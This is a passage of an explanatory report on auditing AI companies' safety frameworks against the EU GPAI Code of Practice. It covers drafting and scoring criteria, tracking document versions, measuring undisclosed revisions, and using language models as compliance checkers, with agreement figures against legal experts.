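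Whether a reader can check a record-keeping duty depends on which documents they have. For example, a Model Report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can count the samples in the report, but someone who has only the system card can't, and should record the item as "not visible" instead of "absent".

Criteria for duties to act should test what a document states, because a reader can't verify from a safety framework what the company actually does. For example, the criterion should be "Does the framework state that the company encrypts its model weights?" rather than "Does the company encrypt its model weights?" A yes then means only that the framework contains the statement.

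### Writing rules for the answers

Each criterion needs a list of the elements that a passage must contain. A workable rule is:

- Covered: the text contains every element on the list.
- Partly covered: it describes the required action but lacks at least one other element.
- Absent: it doesn't describe the action. General statements such as "safety is our highest priority" count as absent.

The tense of a statement can affect whether it meets a criterion. A framework may describe "implemented and planned" measures, but the Model Report must describe the mitigations that the signatory has implemented. "We will encrypt all stored weights" can therefore satisfy a criterion for the framework but fail the corresponding one for the Model Report.

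Many duties apply only under certain conditions, as in the GDPR. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Small companies may give less detail in their Model Reports. Some conditions are mutually exclusive. If no independent evaluator tested the model before release, the company must justify that in its Model Report, and if one did, the company must explain why it chose that evaluator. A checker who applied both criteria to every report would wrongly find a gap in each one. If the documents don't show whether a condition holds, the answer should be "cannot tell".

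Two lawyers should then test the draft criteria by applying them separately to the same documents, comparing their answers and looking for the wording that caused each disagreement. The drafter revises the criteria, and the lawyers try again on different documents. The GDPR researchers had hundreds of policies to draw on, whereas the chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Testing the criteria on current frameworks would therefore leave hardly any unseen ones for the actual check, so the lawyers can test on superseded versions and invented passages instead.

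### A worked example: who is responsible for systemic risk

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the company. It lists four responsibilities:

- Oversight means supervising how the company manages systemic risk.
- Ownership means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring means helping with that work and checking on it.
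- Assurance means telling the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's processes are adequate.

The signatory assigns these responsibilities to its supervisory body, its executives and its operational teams, along with internal and external auditors if it has them. Assigning them is a duty to act, but Measure 1.1 also requires the safety framework to describe how they are assigned, so a missing description is a gap in the document.

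The Code then lists conditions under which Measure 8.1 is "presumed to be fulfilled". One is that a board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees the risk processes. Another is that the executive in charge of support and monitoring doesn't also run research or product development. The presumption applies if a signatory meets all the conditions, as appropriate for its models' risks, but a signatory can also fulfil the measure in another way. The presumption covers only this measure, not compliance with the Act.

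The EU Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* in October 2026. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification. It interprets the measure through the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect. It then compares the measure with practice in other safety-critical industries, sets priorities for companies and provides a detailed checklist.

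The five criteria below come from the wording of the Code, not from the Commission's checklist. All the sample passages are invented. The criterion on independence tests one of the conditions for the presumption, so a signatory can fail it and still meet Measure 8.1.

| Does the framework... | Covered | Partly covered | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| assign oversight of systemic risk management to a supervisory or independent body? | "The board's Risk Committee oversees how we assess and reduce systemic risk." | "The board receives regular updates on model safety." | "Safety matters at every level of our company." |
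| assign management of systemic risks, including the response to serious incidents? | "The Head of Research manages systemic risks and leads our response to serious incidents." | "The Head of Research manages systemic risks." | "Everyone who works on a model is responsible for its safety." |
| assign both support and monitoring? | "The Chief Risk Officer helps teams assess risks and checks that they follow our procedures." | "A specialist team helps researchers to assess risks." | "Our teams work closely together on safety." |
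| assign someone to tell the supervisory body whether the processes are adequate? | "The Head of Internal Audit reports to the board each year on whether our risk processes are adequate." | "Internal Audit reviews our risk processes each year." | "We constantly improve our processes." |
| separate support and monitoring from research and product development? | "The Chief Risk Officer has no role in research or product development." | "The Chief Risk Officer works independently." | No passage on the subject |

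The rules have to name each element in advance because the passages in the "partly covered" column sound reassuring but leave elements out. For example, a board that receives updates may have no responsibility for acting on them, and an annual audit review may never reach the board.

If a framework stated that the Head of Research was also the Chief Risk Officer, a checker should record the independence criterion as "contradicted" rather than "absent". The AI Office learns more from a document that clearly fails the criterion than from one that doesn't address it. The criterion doesn't apply to small companies, because the presumption doesn't require them to separate these roles.

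Real documents will contain passages that fit none of the samples. Suppose a framework gives oversight to a "Safety Council" without naming its members. Read in context and for its purpose, the criterion is only partly covered until the framework says who sits on the council. The passage might pass if taken literally, because the Code gives a council as an example of a suitable independent body. But the glossary describes the supervisory function as monitoring what executives decide, and a council made up of those same executives would be supervising itself. The drafter should add the "partly covered" decision to the rule so that the next reader treats a similar council the same way.

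### "Appropriate", "acceptable" and "state of the art"

Some of the Code's most important words are hard to turn into a rule. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" is what providers of these models accept as best at the time. The "state of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice.

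The companies being assessed therefore help define the standard that applies to them. That standard also changes over time, so a criterion that uses these terms needs a date. A passage that meets the standard in 2026 might fall short in 2028, even if its wording stays the same.

The glossary does not define "acceptable", and each signatory sets its own definition. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to justify their criteria and to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the chance that tests underestimated the model. A reader can check that a framework contains the tiers and the justification, but not whether the company accepts too much risk.

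This freedom makes companies hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats to evaluate biological risks. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies also make consequential judgements about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions.

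An expert can interpret an open term such as "appropriate", taking account of the model and its users. But another expert may reach a different conclusion, and a verdict without reasons is hard for an outsider to dispute. The alternative is to set an explicit threshold in advance.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, take the second approach for high-risk AI systems, which have their own rules in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. They wrote 43 criteria that a computer can test, in six groups covering data, outputs, human oversight, robustness, risk management and logging. Article 15 requires "appropriate levels" of robustness, meaning roughly that the system keeps working properly under errors or attacks. Paul and Nandy turn this into a minimum pass rate:

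threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerated drop)

The baseline is the performance the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The provider also declares how large a drop it will tolerate. The floor comes from the state of the art, for instance from a published benchmark. Suppose the provider claims that its system resists 95% of attacks, the tolerated drop is three percentage points, and the floor is 90%. The threshold is then 92%, so a system that resists 93% passes. If a new benchmark raises the floor to 94%, the same system fails.

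The formula makes the judgement behind a threshold explicit, but someone still has to choose the numbers. A provider can lower its threshold as far as the floor by claiming less or tolerating a larger drop. The floor is therefore the main safeguard, and setting it requires deciding which benchmark represents the state of the art. Paul and Nandy require the provider to record the claim, the tolerated drop and the floor, with their sources, so that an assessor can challenge them.

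Paul and Nandy tried the method on two deployed systems, an advisory chatbot in a regulated field and a generator of marketing text. The method found the same 12 problems as a manual audit by lawyers and engineers, eight in the chatbot and four in the generator. Checking the chatbot took 18 hours instead of 72, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures the program had flagged. One problem concerned human oversight. The company reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4%, which was far too few to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence. Paul and Nandy chose the 5% and 95% figures, which are not in the Act, to make "effectively overseen" testable.

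They acknowledge that the failures they report are gaps "relative to our reading" of the Act, and they expect reasonable people to disagree until enforcement and harmonised standards settle its meaning. Agreement with one manual audit of each system doesn't resolve that uncertainty, and two systems are a small sample.

Their program could also run attacks and inspect logs, while a reader of a safety framework has only the text. A document check can still adopt the practice of declaring each choice. Measure 5.1, for example, requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust" against attempts to get round them. A checker can ask whether the document states how robust the safeguards must be, and whether it explains why that level is enough. Experts should judge separately whether the explanation is convincing, since that is a question of adequacy. The AI Office can ask for more than the document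 contains, because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their reasons for relying on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method and provide them on request.

The Code already sets some thresholds, and anyone drafting criteria should use those instead of inventing their own. For example, a signatory's security must take account of outside attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million.

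### How the same document gets different scores

The percentage of the Code that a framework covers, found by adding up the answers, depends heavily on how the drafter divided the duties. Suppose covered counts as 1, partly covered as 0.5 and absent as 0. A framework that fully covers risk responsibilities, partly covers security and omits incident reporting scores 50% if each is one criterion, but more if the drafter splits risk responsibilities into several criteria.

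| Method of counting | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion for each subject | (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 | 50% |
| Responsibilities split into four criteria | (4 + 0.5 + 0) / 6 | 75% |
| Incident reporting split into four criteria | (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 6 | 25% |
| One criterion each, incident reporting counted twice | (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 | 37.5% |
| One criterion each, no credit for partial coverage | (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 | 33% |

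The framework is identical in every row. Splitting a subject into four criteria quadruples its weight here, although it looks like a neutral drafting choice. It can also reverse a ranking. A second company that covered incident reporting but omitted responsibilities would score 25% where the first scores 75%, and vice versa. A longer list doesn't remove the problem. SaferAI's ratings of companies' frameworks use 65 criteria, and somebody had to decide how many to give each subject.

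*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for scoring tests of AI systems, and these rules would also suit documents. Evaluators report a separate result for each dimension, such as safety or transparency, instead of a single total. If they need a total, they must choose the weights before scoring and justify them for the intended use. They mark items that don't apply instead of scoring them as zero. In the example above, if the security commitment didn't apply to the company's models, leaving it out would give a score of 50%, while counting it as zero would give 33%.

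Raza and colleagues also let certain serious failures override the average. If an AI agent takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases, it gets the lowest safety rating regardless of its other safety results. They have not yet validated the scheme in practice, but Measure 8.1 shows why a document check needs a similar rule. A signatory gets the presumption only if it meets all four conditions, so a framework that meets three would score 75% and still not qualify. If a checker publishes the answer to every criterion, with the passage it is based on, readers can see which condition is missing and recalculate the total with their own weights.

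## Assembling the documents and tracking their revisions

A checker can't apply a criterion such as "Does the framework assign someone to respond to serious incidents?" until they have decided which texts count as the framework. Companies spread their safety policies over several documents and revise them often. Anthropic issued five versions of its main policy between February and July 2026. Two careful checkers can therefore get different results because they read different documents or versions.

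### Which documents to include

A checker can read only the safety frameworks, add companion policies, or add system cards as well. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) left out system cards when they scored twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Zhu (2026) also left them out of *Silent Revision*, an Oxford Internet Institute study of how the frameworks change, but consulted companion documents to see whether a commitment missing from a framework had moved there. Zhu excluded the cards because they report what a company did at one point in time. For example, a card might report that outside experts tested one model for biological risks, but that doesn't commit the company to doing the same for its next model, so a checker who credited the passage under a framework criterion would be treating a single test as a standing commitment.

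The card is still useful for criteria that come from the Model Report, since it is often the closest thing the public can read. Each wider set of documents credits more, and brings its own way of going wrong:

| Documents read | What the check can credit | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework only | Standing commitments in the main policy | Reporting a gap when the commitment is in another policy |
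| Framework and companion policies | Standing commitments wherever the company put them | Treating a goal or a plan as a commitment |
| Both, plus system cards | Tests and safeguards reported for a particular model | Treating one model's tests as a rule for all models |

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a companion to its main policy, contains dated targets for security and other safety work. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) describes these targets as public goals and "not hard commitments". A checker can include the Roadmap but should not give its targets the same credit as commitments.

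The choice of which documents to count matters less if the checker records which document each answer came from. A reader who thinks that only the framework should count can then remove passages from the other documents and recalculate.

### How one company's commitments came to be in two documents

Two Anthropic documents could count as its safety framework. The voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dates from 2023. Anthropic announced the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) in December 2025 as the framework that California's SB 53 requires. On a page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says the FCF also serves "other regulatory requirements". The RSP states that it is not comprehensive and that Anthropic will address any further legal requirements in separate documents.

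A checker who reads only the RSP will report gaps that aren't there. For example, the Code requires every signatory to cover harmful manipulation. The RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, but not manipulation. However, the FCF has had risk tiers for manipulation since March 2026, according to the changelog that Zhu reproduces.

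A commitment can also disappear from one document and appear in the other. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included plans to audit the company's security programme and share the findings with management. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent validation of its risk assessments, checks on a sample of its security controls, and tests by well-known outside experts. Version 3.0, from February 2026, has no such passage, but Version 2 of the FCF, from July 2026, states that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

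Suppose the criterion is "Does the company provide for independent review of its security?" The answer is "absent" if we check only the RSP, but "covered" if we also check the FCF. The result would be weaker under a more demanding criterion, because the FCF passage does not mention sampling or reports to management, details that were lost when the commitment moved there from the RSP.

Zhu, whose study was designed to find such moves, first recorded the audit commitment as removed and changed the entry to "relocated" only after repeat runs of the analysis pointed to the FCF. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 does not connect the two passages. Outsiders can no longer establish when the move happened, because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions of the FCF from the portal that hosts it. The audit passage may have been in both documents for a while, or in neither.

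Other companies' documents need the same care. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Companies may also move text for good reasons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. In October 2026 Anthropic finished a goal on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards and moved it there. The Roadmap logs such changes, but a checker who wants the goal as Anthropic originally set it has to save the archive page too.

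### Storing and identifying each version

A checker should start by choosing a date and listing the version of each document that was in force on that date. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares companies' frameworks with measures of the Code, follows good practice by giving a version and date for each framework it covers. The comparison still aged quickly, because by the end of April 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all replaced the versions it lists.

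Zhu built version lists from the companies' own framework pages, then their announcements, and then copies in the Internet Archive. Zhu used outside trackers' lists only as leads, and didn't treat a gap in the numbering as evidence of a missing version, since a company can skip a number.

For each document, Zhu kept the original file, a plain-text copy, a note of where the file came from, and its SHA-256 hash. The hash is a 64-character string that a program calculates from the file's contents, and changing even a comma produces a different one. Two people can compare hashes to check whether they read the same document.

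The hash should come from the original file, because extracting text from a PDF introduces errors. The text extracted from one copy of OpenAI's framework repeats a passage, and the text from an early copy of Microsoft's has "lor" in place of "low or". ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that monitors companies' documents, hashes the extracted text, and for at least one system card it did not record which version of its extraction software it used. Someone with different software could get a different hash from an identical PDF. Re-saving a PDF may also change the original file's hash without changing any words. A new hash is therefore a reason to compare the texts, and the plain-text copy makes that easy.

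Version labels are not a reliable way to track revisions. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a framework file without giving it a new label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname or a missing line in a table of contents. Two changed what the company had committed to do, and both were in version 1.1 of Meta's framework, whose file Meta replaced in March 2025. The original file covered models that "match or exceed" the most capable existing ones. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled them. Meta also changed the condition under which it would withhold a model from release.

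A citation to "Meta, version 1.1" could refer to either of two files. The date may not show which one is meant, because Zhu dates that version to February 2025 and the Future of Life Institute dates it to July. The safest course is to store both files as separate entries, compare them, and score again if a difference affects a criterion.

System cards change in the same way. ConductAtlas recorded 251 altered sentences when Anthropic replaced the card for Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026. Nearly all the edits were to spacing, punctuation and page numbers. Anthropic also added a changelog.

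### Measuring what companies leave out of their changelogs

An archive lets reviewers compare each new version with the last. Stelling and colleagues had to do this midway through their scoring, when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks. Some commitments had become weaker or less specific. In one passage, xAI wrote only that it "may" share unredacted documents with outside testers and governments. Stelling and colleagues pointed out that, without a changelog, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has learned something or loosened its commitments.

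Zhu measured this using an archive of frameworks from the twelve developers that published them after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The archive holds 43 versions, including files replaced under the same label, and nine companion documents. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, however loosely, from "we must" to "we may".

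Each commitment in the earlier version was retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated in the later one, which also contained some new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a given result. Replacing "we will" with "we aim to" was material, while rewording a sentence at the same strength was not. Zhu treated lists as the Code's glossary does, so dropping an item after "including" was material.

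Zhu then asked what a reader would learn about each material change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, without comparing the two texts. There were three possible answers:

| Result | What changed | What the company's changelog tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta had ruled out releasing models that reach its "high" risk threshold, and now allows it with safeguards | The measure changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
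| Partly announced | Microsoft will discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six | Microsoft is "adjusting the update cadence" |
| Silent | OpenAI's promise to keep enabling external research and government access became a discretionary clause on outside evaluation | None of the twelve items mentions it |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. The strict form counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient form does not:

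strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account of the revision. They contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced:

strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 252 / 392 ≈ 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 ≈ 30%

The two rates differ because, for a third of all changes, the company named the subject but did not say how it had changed.

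| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
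| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no account of any revision. The rates exclude its 88 material changes, which slightly favors xAI. Counting them as silent would raise the overall strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

A long explanation can still leave out material changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words and explains why the company loosened commitments that it had made regardless of what competitors did, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent under the strict rule. One of these silent changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The share of silent changes was slightly lower for changelogs with separate items than for narrative accounts (61% against 70%),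 but with only eight pairs that difference could easily be chance.

The best record of what changed between versions is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight RSP revisions, but Anthropic (2026) lists none for version 3.0, by far the largest recent rewrite. Zhu traced the revision from 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes. The redline showed all five, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted two under the strict rule. However, a redline marks a corrected comma as clearly as a dropped safeguard, and it doesn't show whether a commitment has become stronger or weaker.

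### Which way the commitments moved

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the company weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Only eight were relocations, and leaving them out doesn't change the percentage. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

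That does not mean the frameworks as a whole became weaker, because the 306 changes exclude 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If each new commitment counted as an improvement, weakenings would make up 48% of the total. Counts alone can't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because removing one commitment to withhold a dangerous model may matter more than adding a dozen about paperwork.

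Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict rule, 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) counted as silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The pattern held in seven of the eight pairs. Under the lenient rule, the difference almost disappeared, at 33% against 30%. Companies mentioned the subject of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but were less likely to make clear what they had changed.

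Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a typical case. The old version described progress accelerating, for instance doubling, "from 2020-2024 rates", while the new one refers only to "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. Changelog writers may be keener to describe what they have added than what they have removed.

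### How far to trust the figures

A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually. When the same model repeated the task three times, its codes for what counted as announced often differed from Zhu's. Zhu reread the 249 disputed entries, had new instances of the model code them again without seeing the earlier answers, and settled the remaining differences. The strict rate changed little, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The 30% figure therefore deserves much less confidence than the 64%.

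Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Their chance-corrected agreement with Zhu was at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and on what had happened to the commitment, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced the change. Klaus Krippendorff, whose measure of agreement Zhu used, sets 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was "announced" or "partly announced". They had a modest effect on the totals. The strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under Zhu's.

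No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently, and Zhu had also written the rules and the hypothesis. The models all came from one family, so they may make the same mistakes. Their maker, Anthropic, is also one of the companies in the study. Zhu has released the texts and codes for others to check.

Some of the codes are open to dispute. In the first RSP, Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Version 2.0 allowed temporary measures while the company put the required safeguards in place, which Zhu records as a silent weakening. But those measures had to provide the same level of assurance, and version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training in some circumstances. Another reader might reasonably have coded the change as partly announced, or as smaller than it looks.

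Zhu classified other changes in the companies' favour. Anthropic dropped a commitment to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them. Anthropic's account doesn't mention deletion, but Zhu counted the change as announced because the company had explained that it was making its unilateral commitments more "realistic".

Like a coverage score, the rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. The strict rate is 49% and the lenient rate 20% when counted by section of the document instead of by commitment. Nobody has measured other regulated documents in the same way, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

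### What the Code requires when a document changes

Under Measure 1.3 of the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories must give every framework update a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". They must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe that it has become inadequate or that they aren't following it. The five-day deadline for giving the AI Office the framework also applies to each update.

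Model Reports need the same kind of changelog. A signatory must update the report when something seriously undermines the report's case that the model's risks are acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, a model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed or a more capable model will replace it within a month.

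A signatory that silently replaced its framework without a new version number, as Meta did in March 2025, would not meet Measure 1.3. (Meta made that change before the Code was final, and has not signed it.) But "how and why" doesn't specify how much detail a changelog must give. In the FCF's changelog entry for 2 March 2026, Anthropic writes that it "revised risk tiers in Section 2.4 across all four systemic risk categories" to reflect its latest thinking about threats and capabilities. The entry has a version number, a date, a location and a reason, so it arguably meets the measure in full. However, it doesn't show whether any tier became easier or harder to reach, and the public can't compare the two versions because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier text.

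The AI Office could take a stricter view if it interprets the measure in light of its purpose, since a changelog that hides the direction of a change is of little use for assessing risk. Zhu proposes a more explicit rule requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu would accept a redline, despite its weaknesses.

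A checker should use the changelog as a guide to where to look, and compare the old and new versions of the framework directly. The AI Office can best do this for signatories because it receives the full text of each framework and every update. Outsiders depend on the company leaving old versions online or on someone having saved a copy. The Code requires signatories to keep technical documentation for at least ten years after a model's release, but does not require them to keep superseded frameworks available to the public.

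## Matching passages to criteria by machine and measuring the errors

Once the criteria are written and the documents archived, a program can do the first reading. Checking 100 criteria against three documents takes 300 searches, and each new version of a document has to be searched again. This section uses the criterion on outside testing as an example: "Does the framework provide for external evaluation before release, and does it state how long the evaluators get?" All the framework passages quoted in this section are invented.

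### From document to answer

The program first splits each document into searchable chunks. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a checker for Canadian and Quebec law that uses chunks of 800 characters, roughly a paragraph. Neighbouring chunks share up to 150 characters, so a short sentence on the boundary usually stays whole in one of them. Splitting fails when a promise and its exception end up in different chunks. For example, a framework might promise external evaluation in one paragraph and limit it to "models that substantially exceed our previous ones" two paragraphs later. A program that is given only the first paragraph will give the framework too much credit.

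It helps to split a document at its own sections and keep each heading with its text. Searching by heading alone doesn't work because companies label the same material differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports usage information under 97 section names.

The program then retrieves the chunks most likely to answer the criterion, usually by converting the criterion and every chunk into lists of numbers and picking the closest matches. Someone has to decide how many chunks to pass on. If the limit is five and the framework covers "third-party assessors" in an appendix that ranks sixth, the program will wrongly report a gap. Testers can measure how often retrieval misses the right passage by running it on criteria for which people have already found that passage. Current models can read a typical safety framework whole, which avoids the problem, but retrieval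 is still useful for long system cards.

Good retrieval improves scoring only if the model doing the scoring receives the retrieved passages. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault's checker gives the model the same summary of the law for every text, rather than legal passages chosen for that text. The summary is drawn from the three chunks that best match the query "what are the key points of this document?" As they acknowledge, their retrieval results describe the index and not the scoring.

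An incomplete version history can also mislead the model. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models to spot citations of outdated internet standards documents. Given a correct record of which documents had been replaced, the models caught nearly all of them. When the researchers deleted 24 replacements from the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only one of those 24, although it had caught 23 when given the texts and no record. GPT-5.5 caught 9 with the incomplete record, down from 23 without one. A checker who gives a model a list of superseded frameworks therefore needs to be sure the list is complete.

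Next, a language model judges whether the passages meet the criterion. Its prompt should list the elements the criterion requires and allow answers other than yes and no. The prompts in *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) also offer "unclear", for missing context, and "not applicable". Without such options, a model may treat a missing document as a missing commitment. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model marked a rule as breached because it hadn't received all the documents needed to show compliance.

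A common risk at this step is that the model reads "may" as "will" and mistakes a sentence like "We may invite external evaluators to test new models before release" for a commitment, since nearly all the words are the same. One remedy is to have the model record the actor, action, timing and verb separately, then use a fixed rule to label the passage "covered", "partly covered" or "absent". The program should also store an answer for every criterion, because an overall verdict can hide omissions. *From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications* (2026), on checking trade documents for banks, points out that a system can skip a requirement and still return the correct verdict if the documents happen to satisfy it.

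The model must quote word for word the text that supports its answer, and an ordinary text search then checks that the quotation appears in the archived file. The search should ignore differences in spacing and line breaks, but nothing else. An answer of "absent" has no quotation to check, so the program should list the closest passages it considered. A reviewer can then quickly see whether it missed something.

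A person should decide the doubtful cases, including failed quotations, "unclear" answers and answers that change when the program asks again. Asking again is useful, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. The reviewer should therefore read the passage before the model's explanation, because the explanation can make a wrong answer look reasonable. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), which compares written claims about software with the code, the first author treated the models' labels as proposals and set every final label. Reviewers checked the evidence as well as the model's reasons.

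Finally, the program logs the model version, prompt, settings, raw answers and the hash of each document. Zhu released such a log with the study of framework revisions. The log shows whether a new result might come from a change in the checker rather than in the document. It can't restore a withdrawn model, however. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault had to change models during development because the provider withdrew the one they were using. After any change of model or prompt, the checker should be retested on criteria with known answers.

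### What a verified quotation proves

A verified quotation proves that the words are in the document. It doesn't prove that they satisfy the criterion. Each of these quotations would pass the text search:

| Passage in the framework | What the model quotes | Why the quotation isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| "We will delay release until external evaluators have finished, unless a competitor has released a similar model." | "We will delay release until external evaluators have finished" | It leaves out the exception |
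| "We may give external evaluators four weeks with a new model before release." | The whole sentence | "May" leaves the company free not to |
| "4.2 Four-week external evaluation before release" | The heading | The text below it may promise nothing |
| "External evaluators had four weeks with our last model before its release." | The whole sentence | It reports one test and doesn't cover future models |

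The program can easily reduce some of these errors by rejecting headings, requiring whole sentences and showing the reviewer the surrounding paragraph. But someone still has to decide whether the words contain every element of the criterion, and whether the criterion reflects the law. Paul and Nandy warn that a document or system that passes an automated check has met only the criteria that people encoded in the check.

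Verification is still worth doing, because it catches invented quotations.

### How closely models agree with lawyers

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), first released in October 2025, tests whether language models judge compliance with the AI Act as legal experts do. Hardly any real technical documentation is public, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk AI systems, for uses such as credit scoring, exam monitoring and traffic management. Each excerpt concerns one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers aimed for a third of the excerpts to be compliant and the rest to contain a subtle breach.

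Six people with legal training, from a law student to qualified attorneys, assessed the excerpts. For each excerpt, three of them rated the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). In one excerpt, a company had trained its traffic-safety system mostly on data from wealthy city centres. The company had measured the resulting bias, tried to correct it and warned users about the remaining bias. The three raters gave the excerpt 2, 3 and 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 3, and its explanation was that the company had documented the problem thoroughly but had not solved it.

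The experts often disagreed. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.651, just below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. One excerpt on credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one stricter and one more lenient than the others, and agreement rose to 0.786 without them.

Ten models then did the same task, and the researchers compared their scores with the experts' median. In these results for six of the models, agreement is again chance-corrected, and large differences count for more than small ones:

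| Model | Agreement with experts | Same score | Model scored higher | Model scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. The direction of the errors matters as much as their number, because a model that scores too high tends to miss breaches, while one that scores too low raises false alarms. o3 mini scored more than half of the excerpts too high.

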